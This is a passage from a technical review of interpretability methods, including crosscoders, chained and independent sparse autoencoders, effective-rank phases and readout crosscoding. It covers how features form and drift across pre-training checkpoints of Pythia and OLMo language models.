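Ge and colleagues ran a check that partly answers this concern. For each entry of a small crosscoder with 6,144 entries, they trained a linear probe at every checkpoint to predict, from that checkpoint's activations alone, whether the entry was active. The probe's error was low where the decoder norm was high, with an average correlation of −0.867, so the information was usually present at the checkpoints where the crosscoder placed it. But a correlation this strong can come mostly from the steep rise around step 1,000, so it doesn't establish that the norm tracks small changes later. A probe can also learn to recognise four words from their random embeddings.

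Directions may also appear to rotate slowly after step 1,000 because of how the crosscoder is initialized. Ge and colleagues start the decoders for all checkpoints from the same random matrix. Any trace of that matrix that remains after the crosscoder's training makes directions at different checkpoints more alike. Starting each decoder from a different matrix would show how much of the similarity comes from the model.

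The opposite error, breaking up a feature that was there all along, is better documented. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared the pre-trained and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. A crosscoder with the standard penalty found 3,176 entries with a decoder norm near zero in the pre-trained model, so these seemed to be features that only the chat model had. In fact, the pre-trained model had most of them too. In some cases the penalty had pushed the norm of a weak feature to zero, as in the example with a strength of 0.15. In others, different entries represented the same feature in the pre-trained model.

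For each model, their test finds the factor that makes an entry's contribution best fit that model's activations. A factor close to zero for the pre-trained model means the feature is absent there, and about equal factors mean it is equally present in both models. A crosscoder that keeps a fixed number of the largest contributions in each batch, instead of penalizing every contribution, wrongly presented far fewer shared features as exclusive to one model. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, give another reason for caution, which is that the exclusive entries in their crosscoders tended to be active on many tokens and to mix several meanings.

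This affects the two checkpoint studies differently. Bayazit and colleagues use the standard penalty. Relative indirect effect does not avoid the problem, because removing an entry has no effect at a checkpoint where its decoder norm is zero. Some features that seem new at 286 billion tokens may have existed at 4 billion in a weaker form or under other entries. In the study by Ge and colleagues, the tanh function limits the penalty's effect on strong features, but weak ones are still penalized almost in full. Features may therefore start to form somewhat before their norms begin to rise, and some may only seem to appear abruptly.

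Separate SAEs for each checkpoint have no shared code that could join or split features across time. Ge and colleagues trained such SAEs, but compared them with the crosscoder only on how accurately and sparsely they reconstruct the activations. Checking whether both methods find the same features at the same checkpoints would test continuity more directly, although separately trained dictionaries differ somewhat even when trained on the same model.

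## Individual features followed with a separate dictionary for each checkpoint

A crosscoder uses the same code for every checkpoint, so an entry cannot change its meaning during training. Training a separate SAE on each checkpoint removes this restriction, but the dictionaries have no shared numbering, so researchers have to work out which entries correspond, if any.

### Matching entries between dictionaries

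One solution is to pair the entries after training. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, which can be the cosine between decoder directions or the correlation between the entries' values on the same tokens. Pairing by values is better for measuring how far directions move, because pairing by direction can exclude the features that move most. With the common cosine threshold of 0.7, any feature that turns by more than about 46° is left unmatched, which makes the remaining features look stable.

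Some studies don't pair features across checkpoints. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) trains an SAE on each of six checkpoints of a 1.8-billion-parameter model and compares the sets of features without tracking individual ones. *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) trains one small dictionary on the final checkpoint of Pythia-12B and applies it to 24 earlier ones. Fewer than 3% of the labelled concepts were active during the first 1,000 steps, and more than 99% at the end.

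This method cannot distinguish a missing feature from one whose direction has changed. The share of active concepts fell by 32 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, then rose by 56 over the next 10,000. The model is unlikely to have lost and relearned so much, and Sawmya and colleagues suggest that it may have reorganized its representations. Dictionaries for the readout have a similar limitation. In a study by He and colleagues, one trained on the final checkpoint reconstructed early checkpoints poorly.

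### A chain of dictionaries

SAE-Track, a method from Xu and colleagues, preserves the numbering of dictionary entries across checkpoints. It starts the first dictionary from random weights and each later one from the trained dictionary of the previous checkpoint. Entry 500 therefore begins as a copy of the previous entry 500, and it should need only a small adjustment because nearby checkpoints have similar activations.

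Xu and colleagues used layer 4 of Pythia-410M for their main results. They trained the dictionary for step 0 on 300 million tokens, the next four dictionaries on 5 million each, and the rest on 15 million each. The chain includes every checkpoint up to step 23,000 and every fifth one after that.

The numbering follows dictionary entries, and an entry may not correspond to the same model feature throughout training. If an entry responds to one word early on and another word later, the model may have represented both words all along while only the dictionary entry changed. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't track every initial feature. Features can merge, checkpoints can be too far apart, and even two dictionaries trained on the same activations can select different features.

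### Token-level and concept-level features

Xu and colleagues distinguish token-level features, which respond mainly to one token such as "century", from concept-level features, which respond to related tokens. One concept-level feature responds to both "authentication" and "getRole()", which both relate to checking a user's identity. Token-level features were present at step 0, when most other dictionary entries responded to unrelated tokens. Concept-level features formed gradually, and the examples of partly formed ones come from steps 5,000 to 11,000, or 3% to 8% of the way through training.

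Even a feature for a single token can change its meaning during training. One such feature initially responded to "firm" in both "issued a firm threat" and "landscape design firm". By the end of training, it responded to "firm" only when the word meant "company".

To measure formation, Xu and colleagues take the *k* tokens, in their contexts, that activate a feature most strongly at the final checkpoint. They then run the same text through each earlier checkpoint and compare those tokens' activations:

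*M*(*t*) = average cosine between the *k* tokens' activations − average cosine between random tokens' activations

With *k* = 25, the first average covers 300 pairs. A high value means the model already represents the tokens similarly. For most concept-level features, *M* was low at first, rose smoothly and then levelled off. Token-level features usually had high values from the start, because even an untrained model gives every occurrence of "century" the same embedding.

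Repeated words also raise the initial value for broader features. Suppose a feature's 25 examples contain "utilized" 15 times and "utilizing" 10 times. In half of the 300 pairs, both examples then contain the same word. If the activations in those pairs have a cosine of 1 and those in all other pairs have a cosine of 0, *M* is about 0.5 before the model has learned that the two forms are related. The rise from that starting value is therefore more informative than the value itself.

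*M* can also fall when the feature hasn't changed. Early in the training of one GPT-2 model, nearly all activations pointed in almost the same direction. The average cosine between random tokens therefore approached 1, which pushed *M* towards zero for every feature.

This version of *M* uses the final dictionary to select the tokens and the model's activations to determine the rest. One advantage is that it doesn't depend on the dictionaries of earlier checkpoints, so the evidence for gradual formation doesn't rely on the chain. However, the measure leaves out any feature that disappeared before the end of training.

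### Directions that move after the meaning has settled

Xu and colleagues also computed the cosine between each entry's decoder direction at every checkpoint and its final direction. The cosines were mostly low at first, then rose rapidly and levelled off near 1. The pattern was much the same in Pythia-160M, Pythia-1.4B and deeper layers of Pythia-410M.

A random walk with Pythia's learning-rate schedule also produces a steep rise followed by a plateau, so these three phases don't by themselves show that directions converge. A more distinctive finding comes from comparing the directions with the features' meanings. Xu and colleagues read the text that activated each feature most strongly, and called the feature "formed" once its meaning stayed the same until the end of training. When they plotted the paths of randomly chosen decoder directions, the directions kept moving after the features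 had formed.

Some of this movement is expected for token-level features. A feature that responds to "century" throughout training counts as formed from step 0, when its direction comes from a random embedding. Everything the model later learns about the word can then appear as drift of a formed feature.

One reason a direction can move without changing the feature's meaning is that the model may be reducing interference between features. Suppose the plural feature has a direction of length 1, and the model later adds a feature for dates, also of length 1, at 60° to it. Every date now adds 0.5 to the plural reading. Turning the plural direction 30° away from the date direction makes the two perpendicular and removes this error. If the layers that use the plural feature also adjust, the feature still responds to "students" and not to "student".

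Second, the model may add information to its representations of the same tokens. Suppose it learns something new about "century" and adds a perpendicular component half as long as the original vector. The best decoder direction for those tokens then turns by 27°, although the feature still responds to the same word. Someone who compared only the words the feature responds to would miss this further learning.

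### The same pattern in independent dictionaries

In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference in timing without using a chain. They trained separate SAEs on seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M and paired entries whose values on the same tokens correlated at 0.5 or higher. They focused on "persistent carriers", which they could follow through at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. There were 51 in Pythia-160M and 49 in Pythia-410M.

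By step 1,000 (0.7% of the way through training), 73% of the smaller model's carriers and 59% of the larger model's already existed. They responded to largely the same tokens as at the end of training, but their decoder directions had little relation to the final ones. In Pythia-160M, replacing the carriers' final directions with those from step 1,000 raised the loss by 0.96 nats, about as much as removing the carriers did (0.90 nats).

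The carriers make up about 2% of the active entries in Pythia-160M's final dictionaries. Stecher and colleagues selected them for having stable values, so their early stability is partly a result of the selection. Most of the damage from removing them came from 19 carriers without a clear interpretation, many of which respond to stray characters and fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean text. Removing the other 32 had almost no effect.

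The late change in direction is also hard to interpret because each dictionary was trained on only 256,000 activations (4,000 steps of 64). Stecher and colleagues found similar numbers of carriers with other seeds, but that doesn't show how much the decoder directions vary between seeds. A suitable control would replace the carriers' directions with those of matching entries from a second dictionary for the final checkpoint. If that swap also raised the loss by almost 0.9 nats, the original result would not be evidence that the model's directions had changed.

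### How much a dictionary depends on its seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted an entry as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched those of the same entry in the other dictionary with a cosine of at least 0.7. Only 30% of entries were shared between seeds in a dictionary of 131,000 entries for an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, and 42% in a dictionary of 32,768 entries for Pythia-160M. Across nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of the entries in each had no match in any other. Many of these unmatched entries had clear interpretations, so a feature with a convincing label may not reappear in another dictionary.

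This variation could make features seem short-lived. Suppose the model doesn't change after step 1,000, and each new dictionary has an independent 42% chance of recovering any given feature. Only 1.3% of the features would then be recovered at all five transitions between Stecher and colleagues' last six checkpoints.

Some features are much more likely to reappear than others. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2. For each entry, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that entry's. About 52% of the entries had a match in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about 10% had a match in at most 5%. How long a feature appears to last across checkpoints may therefore reflect how reliably dictionaries find it.

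In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with three seeds on several models. Their dictionaries, like most in these studies, were TopK SAEs, which keep the *k* largest values in the code and set the rest to zero.

| Study | Model | Dictionary | Entries that reappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 entries | 30%, between two seeds |
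| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 entries, TopK | 42%, between two seeds |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 entries, TopK | 52%, in at least 95% of the other seeds |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 entries, ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 76% to 81%, in at least 95% of the other seeds |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M | 8,192 entries, TopK | 64%, in both other seeds |
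| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-410M | 16,384 entries, TopK | 56%, in both other seeds |

The fourth row matters most for SAE-Track, because Xu and colleagues also used ReLU and a sparsity penalty. Their dictionaries may therefore depend less on the seed than the 30% figure suggests. However, other settings matter too. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), when only the number of active entries changed, 76% of the entries in a dictionary of 512 still had a match, but only 50% did in a dictionary of 32,768. With a sparsity penalty, the number of active entries can change from one checkpoint to the next, which could also alter the features.

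### Unstable entries in stable subspaces

An entry that fails to reappear isn't necessarily noise. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the entries that rarely reappeared were concentrated in fewer directions, with an effective rank of 59% to 65% of the layer's dimensions, compared with about 80% for the other entries. The main directions of these entries in one dictionary also accounted well for the rarely reappearing entries in another. Dictionaries trained from different seeds therefore covered much the same subspace but divided it into different features.

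To test this explanation, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known features. Eighty had unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Dictionaries trained with different seeds recovered the first 80 almost perfectly, but an entry for one of the other 20 had only about a 25% chance of reappearing under another seed. With so many features in a plane, the dictionary can reconstruct the activations about equally well with several sets of directions.

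The same ambiguity can look like drift between checkpoints. If two checkpoints' dictionaries divide the same plane differently, every individual direction appears to turn even though the model hasn't changed. Comparing the subspaces spanned by groups of entries would show that the plane is the same. Chained dictionaries are less likely to have this problem because each one starts from the previous one's directions.

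Lim and colleagues found that more crowded dictionary entries were more likely to reappear across seeds. They measured crowding as an entry's average cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Given one stable and one unstable entry, crowding alone identified the stable one 82% of the time, compared with 61% for activation frequency.

Matched entries were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the next-best match had a correlation near zero, so the crowded entries were not just matching another direction nearby. Lim and colleagues suggest that crowded regions may contain important concepts that dictionaries consistently represent, and that isolated entries may be accidents of the starting weights. This is a reason not to dismiss drift in a crowded region as dictionary noise.

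Longer dictionary training reduces seed dependence but doesn't remove it. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, about 8% of the entries were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. When they trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, very few entries reappeared reliably, so dictionaries for early checkpoints are probably less reproducible than those for late ones. This difference alone could make decoder directions seem to stabilize during pre-training, even if the model's features changed direction at a constant rate.

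### Stability and stabilization

Agreement between two dictionaries is also ambiguous if they started from the same weights. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) distinguish stability, where two runs agree at the end of training, from stabilization, where runs with different starting points come to agree during training. Only stabilization is evidence that the data led both runs to the same solution.

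Brzozowski and Chung's example is the archetypal SAE, whose directions must stay close to averages of real activations. Earlier work reported that these dictionaries were unusually stable across runs, but those runs had started with identical decoder directions, so the distance between them was zero before training. When Brzozowski and Chung gave the runs different starting directions, the average cosine distance fell from 0.88 to about 0.35 after 50 million tokens. Ordinary TopK SAEs with random starting directions reached about 0.17, so the archetypal design slowed convergence. In a separate experiment, giving ordinary SAEs the same starting directions nearly halved their final distance, from 0.200 to 0.112.

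The effect of a shared start can last a long time. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) trained SAEs on Pythia-70M for about 200 million activations each. Some had different seeds, and two had the same starting weights but received the text in a different order. During training, the overlap between SAEs with different seeds rose to 0.198, while the overlap between the two with the same starting weights fell to 0.300. The shared start thus accounted for about a third of the remaining agreement between those two.

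In SAE-Track, each dictionary starts as an exact copy of the previous one and trains for at most 15 million tokens. Neighbouring dictionaries may be similar because the model's features have stayed the same, or because the new dictionary hasn't trained long enough to diverge. The late plateau in the cosine curves is therefore weak evidence that features have stopped changing.

Starting each dictionary from the previous checkpoint's dictionary cannot explain the drift, because it keeps directions where they were. But continued training can move a dictionary's directions even if the model's activations stay the same. This method can therefore underestimate real movement and also add movement that did not occur in the model.

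### SAE-Track's control experiments

In the first of two controls, Xu and colleagues trained a dictionary from random weights on the final checkpoint. Its loss, reconstruction error, explained variance and number of active entries were similar to those of the last dictionary in the chain. The chained dictionary therefore works about as well, but it may not contain the same features. Paulo and Belrose compared dictionaries that also had the same training objective and data, and many of their features differed.

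In the second control, Xu and colleagues ran the chain backwards, from the final checkpoint to the first, to rule out the possibility that early features use up the dictionary's capacity and leave too little for later ones. The curves for formation and direction kept the same overall shape, which is good evidence against that explanation.

However, reversing the chain doesn't rule out movement caused by dictionary training, because such movement would accumulate and produce the same shape of curve from either end. Suppose the model never changes, but retraining turns each decoder direction by 10° at every link, in an independent direction each time. Over the 24 links between step 23,000 and the end, the cosine would fall to cos(10°)²⁴, or 0.69. Over the whole chain of 57 links, it would fall to 0.42.

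The two chains could still provide a stronger test. Since the backward chain starts from the final dictionary, its entries are numbered the same way as the forward chain's. Comparing entry 500 from both chains at step 68,000, for example, would show whether the result depends on the dictionary's history. Close agreement would suggest that the model's activations determine the direction.

The drift is unlikely to come entirely from the dictionaries, because Pythia-70M's activations rotate substantially after step 3,000. This rotation shows that a model itself changes the directions in which it represents information, but it does not show how much of the drift in Pythia-410M has the same cause.

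### Measuring drift against disagreement between seeds

A sound test needs several dictionaries for each checkpoint, with different starting weights and different orders of training text. The researcher should pair entries by their values on the same tokens and only then compare their directions. Let *s*ₜ be the average cosine between matching entries from two seeds at checkpoint *t*, *s*_T the same average at the final checkpoint, and *c* the average between dictionaries from the two checkpoints, also with different seeds. If the dictionaries' errors are independent, the correction for probe noise becomes

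cos(movement) ≈ *c* / √(*s*ₜ × *s*_T)

For Pythia-410M, Lim and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.75 between each dictionary entry and its best match in another seed. Suppose *s*ₜ and *s*_T both have this value. If *c* is also 0.75, the apparent turn of 41° is no larger than the disagreement between seeds, so it is not evidence that the model's features have moved. If *c* is 0.60, the apparent turn is 53° and the estimated movement is 37°.

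The correction should use only features that reappear across seeds at both checkpoints. For the others, the dictionaries may have divided a subspace differently, which would violate the formula's assumption that errors are small and independent. Researchers should report how many features they exclude, because results for the features that are easiest to recover may not apply to the rest.

Using several chains with independent starting weights would make this feasible. One chain of the kind Xu and colleagues used needs about 1.1 billion training tokens, whereas training all 58 dictionaries separately on 300 million tokens each would take 17.4 billion. Five chains would therefore need about a third as many tokens as one full set of separate dictionaries. If the chains started far apart and grew closer at a given checkpoint, that would be evidence of stabilization. Repeatedly retraining an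 additional chain's dictionary on one unchanged checkpoint could show how much drift comes from retraining alone.

Researchers can also check a feature's direction without training more dictionaries. They can choose a fixed set of tokens that activate the feature, average those tokens' activations at each checkpoint, and subtract the average activation of other tokens. They can estimate the sampling error by splitting the tokens in half and comparing the directions computed from each half. If the direction changes by much more than that error between two checkpoints, the change comes from the model's activations.

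## Changes in dimensionality and in the output matrix

Changes in dimensionality and in the output matrix need separate measures, because a similarity curve doesn't identify them. The activations can spread over more directions or concentrate in fewer. A change in the output matrix alters the model's predictions even where the hidden states stay the same.

### Effective rank and eigenspectrum decay

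The effective rank of a layer's activations, or RankMe, has the same formula as the effective rank of a weight matrix, but *p*ᵢ is now the share of the total variance along principal direction *i*:

RankMe = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

In the eight-word example, the plural and human features have variances of 100 and 1, so RankMe is 1.06. It would be 2 if the variances were equal.

Eigenspectrum decay measures how quickly these variances, the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, fall from the largest to the smallest. The researcher fits a power law in which the *i*-th largest variance is proportional to *i*^−α. With α = 1, the second direction has half the variance of the first, and with α = 2 it has a quarter.

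| α | Variances along four directions | RankMe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.25 | 3.46 |
| 2 | 1, 0.25, 0.11, 0.06 | 2.43 |

If RankMe differs between two checkpoints, the arrangement of the inputs' representations has changed, because rotation and overall scaling don't affect RankMe. But RankMe can stay constant while training replaces every feature.

### Collapse, expansion and compression

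In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues computed both measures for OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion. They ran 15,000 passages of web text through each checkpoint and kept the last layer's activation for the last token of each passage. The loss fell almost steadily throughout pre-training, but RankMe fell, rose and fell again.

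| Phase | Name in the paper | RankMe | What the model's output does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse | "warmup" | drops quickly | repeats itself without regard to the context |
| Expansion | "entropy-seeking" | rises two- to threefold | comes to match the frequencies of short phrases |
| Compression | "compression-seeking" | falls | answers many more trivia questions correctly |

The collapse coincides with the rise of the learning rate, which in Pythia ends at step 1,430, or 1% of the run. OLMo 2 7B produced the repetitive text at step 1,000, 0.1% of the way through the first training stage. No comparable event marks the turn from expansion to compression, and that turn may not be the last. Li, Agrawal and colleagues note that OLMo 2 7B may expand and compress again late in training. When they fine-tuned successive checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, the later checkpoints had a higher RankMe.

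Other studies found parts of the same sequence. *The Shape of Learning* (2023) describes a sharp early rise in the intrinsic dimension of activations, followed by a decline. In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026), a related measure for Pythia-1.4B drops sharply, recovers and falls again late in training. RankMe also rose and then fell in the models of *Logic Before Language*, but the timing and size of the changes varied between groups of layers. The phases also occur in the same order at different depths in Pythia and OLMo, so their order seems more general than their timing.

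The collapse may depend on starting from random weights as well as on the learning rate. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) compares two models trained on time series, such as sensor readings. RankMe collapsed and then expanded in the model that started from random weights, but it seemed not to collapse in the one that started from a trained language model.

### The phases and the model's abilities

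To link expansion to memorization, Li, Agrawal and colleagues compared Pythia's predictions with those of a simple lookup model. The lookup model finds the longest stretch of text at the end of the context that also occurs in the training data, and predicts whatever followed it there. For trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset, that stretch was at most five tokens long 89% of the time. The rank correlation between the two models' probabilities for the answers rose during expansion, peaked near its end, and then levelled off or fell slightly.

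Accuracy on TriviaQA rose steeply at about the time this correlation levelled off, so most of the gain came during compression. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, rose during both phases. Li, Agrawal and colleagues conclude that models learn short-range statistics during expansion and long-range dependencies during compression. TriviaQA probably doesn't test long-range dependencies, since its questions are short and a model can fail them because it hasn't yet learned a rare fact.

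Across checkpoints, SciQ accuracy correlated negatively with RankMe, with coefficients from −0.62 to −0.89 depending on the model. But accuracy also rose during the expansion phase, when RankMe was rising, so the sign of the correlation depends on how many checkpoints come from each phase. Li, Agrawal and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational.

Behavioural phases can also begin after different amounts of text in different models. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) predicts models' probabilities from the frequencies of single tokens and longer phrases. Single-token frequencies gain influence first, and the influence of both kinds of frequency later stabilizes. Models trained on about 0.5 million tokens per step generally entered the phases in fewer steps than Pythia, which uses about 2 million. The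 number of tokens therefore explained the timing no better than the number of steps did.

### A possible cause of compression

Li, Agrawal and colleagues reproduced the three phases in a very small model with a linear feature extractor and a linear readout. Let *F* be its table of features, *W* its readout, and *E* the table of prediction errors, meaning the correct probabilities minus the predicted ones. Training by gradient descent with learning rate η changes them at the rates

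d*F*/d*t* = η*EW*ᵀ and d*W*/d*t* = η*F*ᵀ*E*

Each table's growth depends on the other. If *F*ᵀ*F* equals *WW*ᵀ at the start, the two stay equal, so the features and the readout share the same main directions and singular values. The *i*-th singular value then grows at the rate

dσᵢ/d*t* = η*g*ᵢσᵢ

where *g*ᵢ measures how well direction *i* matches the remaining errors. A direction that is already strong therefore tends to grow faster. This isn't enough to cause compression, however. If *g*ᵢ were the same for every direction, all the singular values would grow by the same factor and RankMe would stay constant. The strong directions must also match the remaining errors better.

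In the small model, they did so late in training. The model first separated the common classes, which correspond to frequent tokens. Its features then expanded as its predictions for those classes became more confident. When it began to separate the rare classes, it had no unused dimensions and reused existing directions, mainly the strongest ones.

Compression required that some classes be more common than others and that there be fewer dimensions than classes. If either condition was missing, RankMe kept rising after the initial phase. When the model minimized squared error instead of cross-entropy, RankMe rose and then levelled off. Language models meet both conditions. Pythia-1B, for example, has 2,048 dimensions and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. But the derivation assumes that learning from one example leaves the features of all other examples unchanged, which is far from true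 of a transformer.

### Late compression and claims of early stability

CKA between two checkpoints can be high even when training has compressed the representations a great deal. Its maximum is the cosine between the two checkpoints' lists of variances, each sorted from largest to smallest. For example, if training raises α from 1 to 1.2 in a layer with 2,048 dimensions, RankMe falls from 281 to 89, but CKA can still be 0.99 because the directions with the most variance dominate both lists.

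Diehl Martinez and colleagues found that most layers of the larger Pythia models resemble their final state by 20% of training. This finding is therefore compatible with strong compression afterwards. Compression means that the arrangement of the activations does not stop changing early, but it doesn't show that features are still forming, because every feature can keep its direction and meaning if training only shrinks some directions relative to others.

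The weak directions matter for the model's performance, though. Li, Agrawal and colleagues tested SciQ accuracy with the strongest principal directions removed from the activations, and again with only those directions kept.

| Model | All directions | Without the top 10 | Only the top 10 | Only the top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 84% | 85% | 23% | 32% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 90% | 89% | 20% | 33% |
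| OLMo 2 7B | 97% | 97% | 16% | 31% |

Each question has four options, so random guessing gives 25% accuracy. The top ten directions were neither necessary nor sufficient for the task. A CKA curve can therefore level off while the directions the task depends on are still changing.

### Two sources of a change in logits

A token's score, the dot product of the last hidden state *h* with the token's row *w* of the readout, is called its logit. Between two checkpoints, it changes by

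Δlogit = Δ*h* · *w* + *h* · Δ*w* + Δ*h* · Δ*w*

In this equation from He and colleagues, the first term comes from the change in the hidden state *h*, the second from the change in the readout *w*, and the third from both changing together. Suppose *h* moves from (1, 1) to (2, 3) and *w* from (1, 0) to (1, 1). The logit rises by 4, from 1 to 5. The hidden state accounts for 1 of those points, the readout for 1, and the joint term for 2. The logits show only the total, so a researcher who uses the model's answers to date a feature can't tell whether the feature or the readout has changed.

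### A dictionary for the readout

To find when the output matrix itself changes, He and colleagues fitted crosscoders to its rows instead of to activations, a method they call parameter-trajectory crosscoding. The crosscoder gives each token one code, shared by 32 checkpoints, and uses it to reconstruct the token's row at each checkpoint. A dictionary entry thus represents a group of tokens whose rows share a direction. The method requires only the saved weights and covers the whole vocabulary, including tokens that rarely appear in a sample of text.

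They fitted dictionaries to Pythia-160M, Pythia-1B, Pythia-6.9B and OLMo 2 7B, after subtracting the average row and rescaling each checkpoint. The dictionaries explained 81% to 92% of the variance, but some of the variance they missed affects predictions. When the reconstructed readout replaced the original, the final Pythia-1B model kept the same most likely token in only 70% of cases.

He and colleagues then looked for a period in which several kinds of change coincide. Between each checkpoint and the next, they measured six things:

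- changes in the entries' decoder norms;
- changes in how often the entries are active;
- rotation of the decoder directions;
- movement towards or away from the final directions;
- turnover among the strongest entries;
- the number of entries that reach their peak.

They combined the six curves into one score for each window of training. Each window ended at about 3.2 times the step at which it began. For comparison, they shifted the curves in time relative to each other, which preserves each curve's shape but removes any coincidence in their timing.

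In all three Pythia models, the score peaked between steps 512 and about 1,600 (0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training). This peak was distinguishable from the shifted curves, with *p* = 0.005 for the two smaller models and 0.04 for the largest. The score peaked in the same window for 20 of 21 Pythia dictionaries with different settings. In OLMo 2 7B, it peaked between steps 9,000 and 28,000 (1% to 3% of the first training stage), but this peak was not clearly distinguishable from chance (*p* = 0.12).

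The window is less precise than its limits suggest, because it contains only two saved checkpoints, at steps 512 and 1,000. It is also less certain in Pythia-6.9B. When He and colleagues resampled the dictionary entries, a third of the samples gave a window of steps 9,000 to 28,000 instead (6% to 20% of that model's run). A simpler measure, movement of the readout's ten main directions, peaked somewhat earlier in all three models, between steps 128 and 512.

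Change can also continue after its rate peaks. Few entries were strongest during the window. Most were strongest earlier, between steps 16 and 128, or, in the two smaller models, near the end of training. The early entries faded during the window.

The shares of entries that fade, persist or appear late depend heavily on how the dictionary is fitted. For Pythia-160M, the share of persistent entries was below 1% with a weak sparsity penalty and 83% with a strong one. For Pythia-1B, 24% of entries were strong early and then decayed, but this fell to 0.02% in a dictionary fitted to checkpoints from step 256 onwards, even though the weights were the same. These shares therefore cannot show how much of the readout has finished changing, and feature lifetimes from activation crosscoders may be unreliable for the same reason.

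### Word categories in the readout

The rows also become organized by meaning during this period. He and colleagues trained probes on the rows of Pythia-160M's output matrix to recognize 35 word categories, such as nouns for animals, from the lexical database WordNet. Median accuracy, averaged over members and non-members of a category, rose from 50% before training to 87% at the end.

All 35 categories passed a low threshold (about 55%) by step 1,000, and 33 had their largest gain between steps 128 and 1,000. When variants of a word, such as "dog" and "Dog", had to be on the same side of the split between training and test words, 34 categories still passed, and the final median accuracy was 84%. Learning continued after the window, however, with median accuracy rising from 17 percentage points above the control probes at step 512 to 27 points above them at the end.

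### Early hidden states with later readouts

A readout swap measures the readout's contribution directly by scoring one checkpoint's hidden states with another checkpoint's readout. After "The keys to the cabinet", Pythia-1B at step 1,000 scores "is" higher than "are". With the final checkpoint's readout, the same hidden state yields a higher score for "are". Over 320 prompts of this kind, the swap raised accuracy from 80% to 92.5%.

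This gain depends on how the final readout's rows are oriented relative to the hidden states, rather than on the distances and angles between the rows. He and colleagues rotated the final readout to match the step-1,000 readout as closely as possible, which preserves those distances and angles, and accuracy fell to 57%. The rotation is a harsh test, because it fits all 50,000 rows at once and may misalign the few directions that matter for agreement.

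Those directions are few. He and colleagues found that eight dictionary entries carried almost the entire difference between the singular and plural verb. Removing them from the reconstructed final readout lowered accuracy on step-1,000 hidden states from 90% to 49%, and keeping only those eight gave 94%. When they instead removed the eight directions from the hidden states and used the model's own readout, accuracy fell from 78% to 50%, although the edit removed at most 1% of the hidden state's length.

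On ordinary text, the readout from an intermediate checkpoint works better than the final one on hidden states from early checkpoints. The table shows which checkpoint's readout gave the lowest next-token loss on Wikipedia articles when applied to Pythia-1B's hidden states, and how much lower that loss was than with the readout from the hidden states' own checkpoint.

| Hidden states from | Best readout, nine languages | Gain | Best readout, English | Gain |
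|---|---|---|---|---|
| step 256 | step 1,000 | 1.50 nats | step 512 | 0.05 nats |
| step 512 | step 1,000 | 0.15 nats | step 1,000 | 0.06 nats |
| step 1,000 | step 1,000 | – | step 2,000 | not distinguishable from 0 |

English made up only 2% of the predictions in this test but most of Pythia's training data. The readout thus lagged far behind the hidden states for languages the model had rarely seen, but only slightly for English.

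The swaps also showed that the step 116,000 checkpoint of Pythia-1B is faulty or unusual. Hidden states from step 47,000 had a loss of 2.5 nats with the readout from step 102,000, 5.6 with the one from step 116,000, and 3.0 with the one from step 130,000. Pythia-160M had no such spike. If Pythia-1B's outputs change suddenly near step 116,000, that readout is the first thing to check.

### Information before expression

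He and colleagues call information available if a linear probe can read it from the last hidden state, and natively expressed if the model's own readout gives the correct answer the higher score. The two can differ because a probe may use any direction, whereas the model can use only the difference between the two answers' rows in the output matrix.

| Task | Model | Probe, step 0 | Probe, step 512 | Own readout, step 512 | Own readout, step 2,000 | Own readout, end |
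|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The keys to the cabinet" | Pythia-6.9B | 60% | 93% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| "The keys to the cabinet" | Pythia-1B | 45% | 97% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| "The author that admires the senators" | Pythia-1B | 56% | 100% | 22% | 55% | 79% |
| "himself" or "herself" after a name | Pythia-6.9B | 60% | 63% | 48% | 90% | 99% |

For the first kind of sentence, subject number was available by step 512, but neither the model's own readout nor any other intermediate readout did better than chance. Native expression had risen by step 1,000, the next checkpoint tested, so the lag may be shorter than the gap between the two checkpoints. For "himself" and "herself", the probe and the readout improved together, so the lag does not occur in every case.

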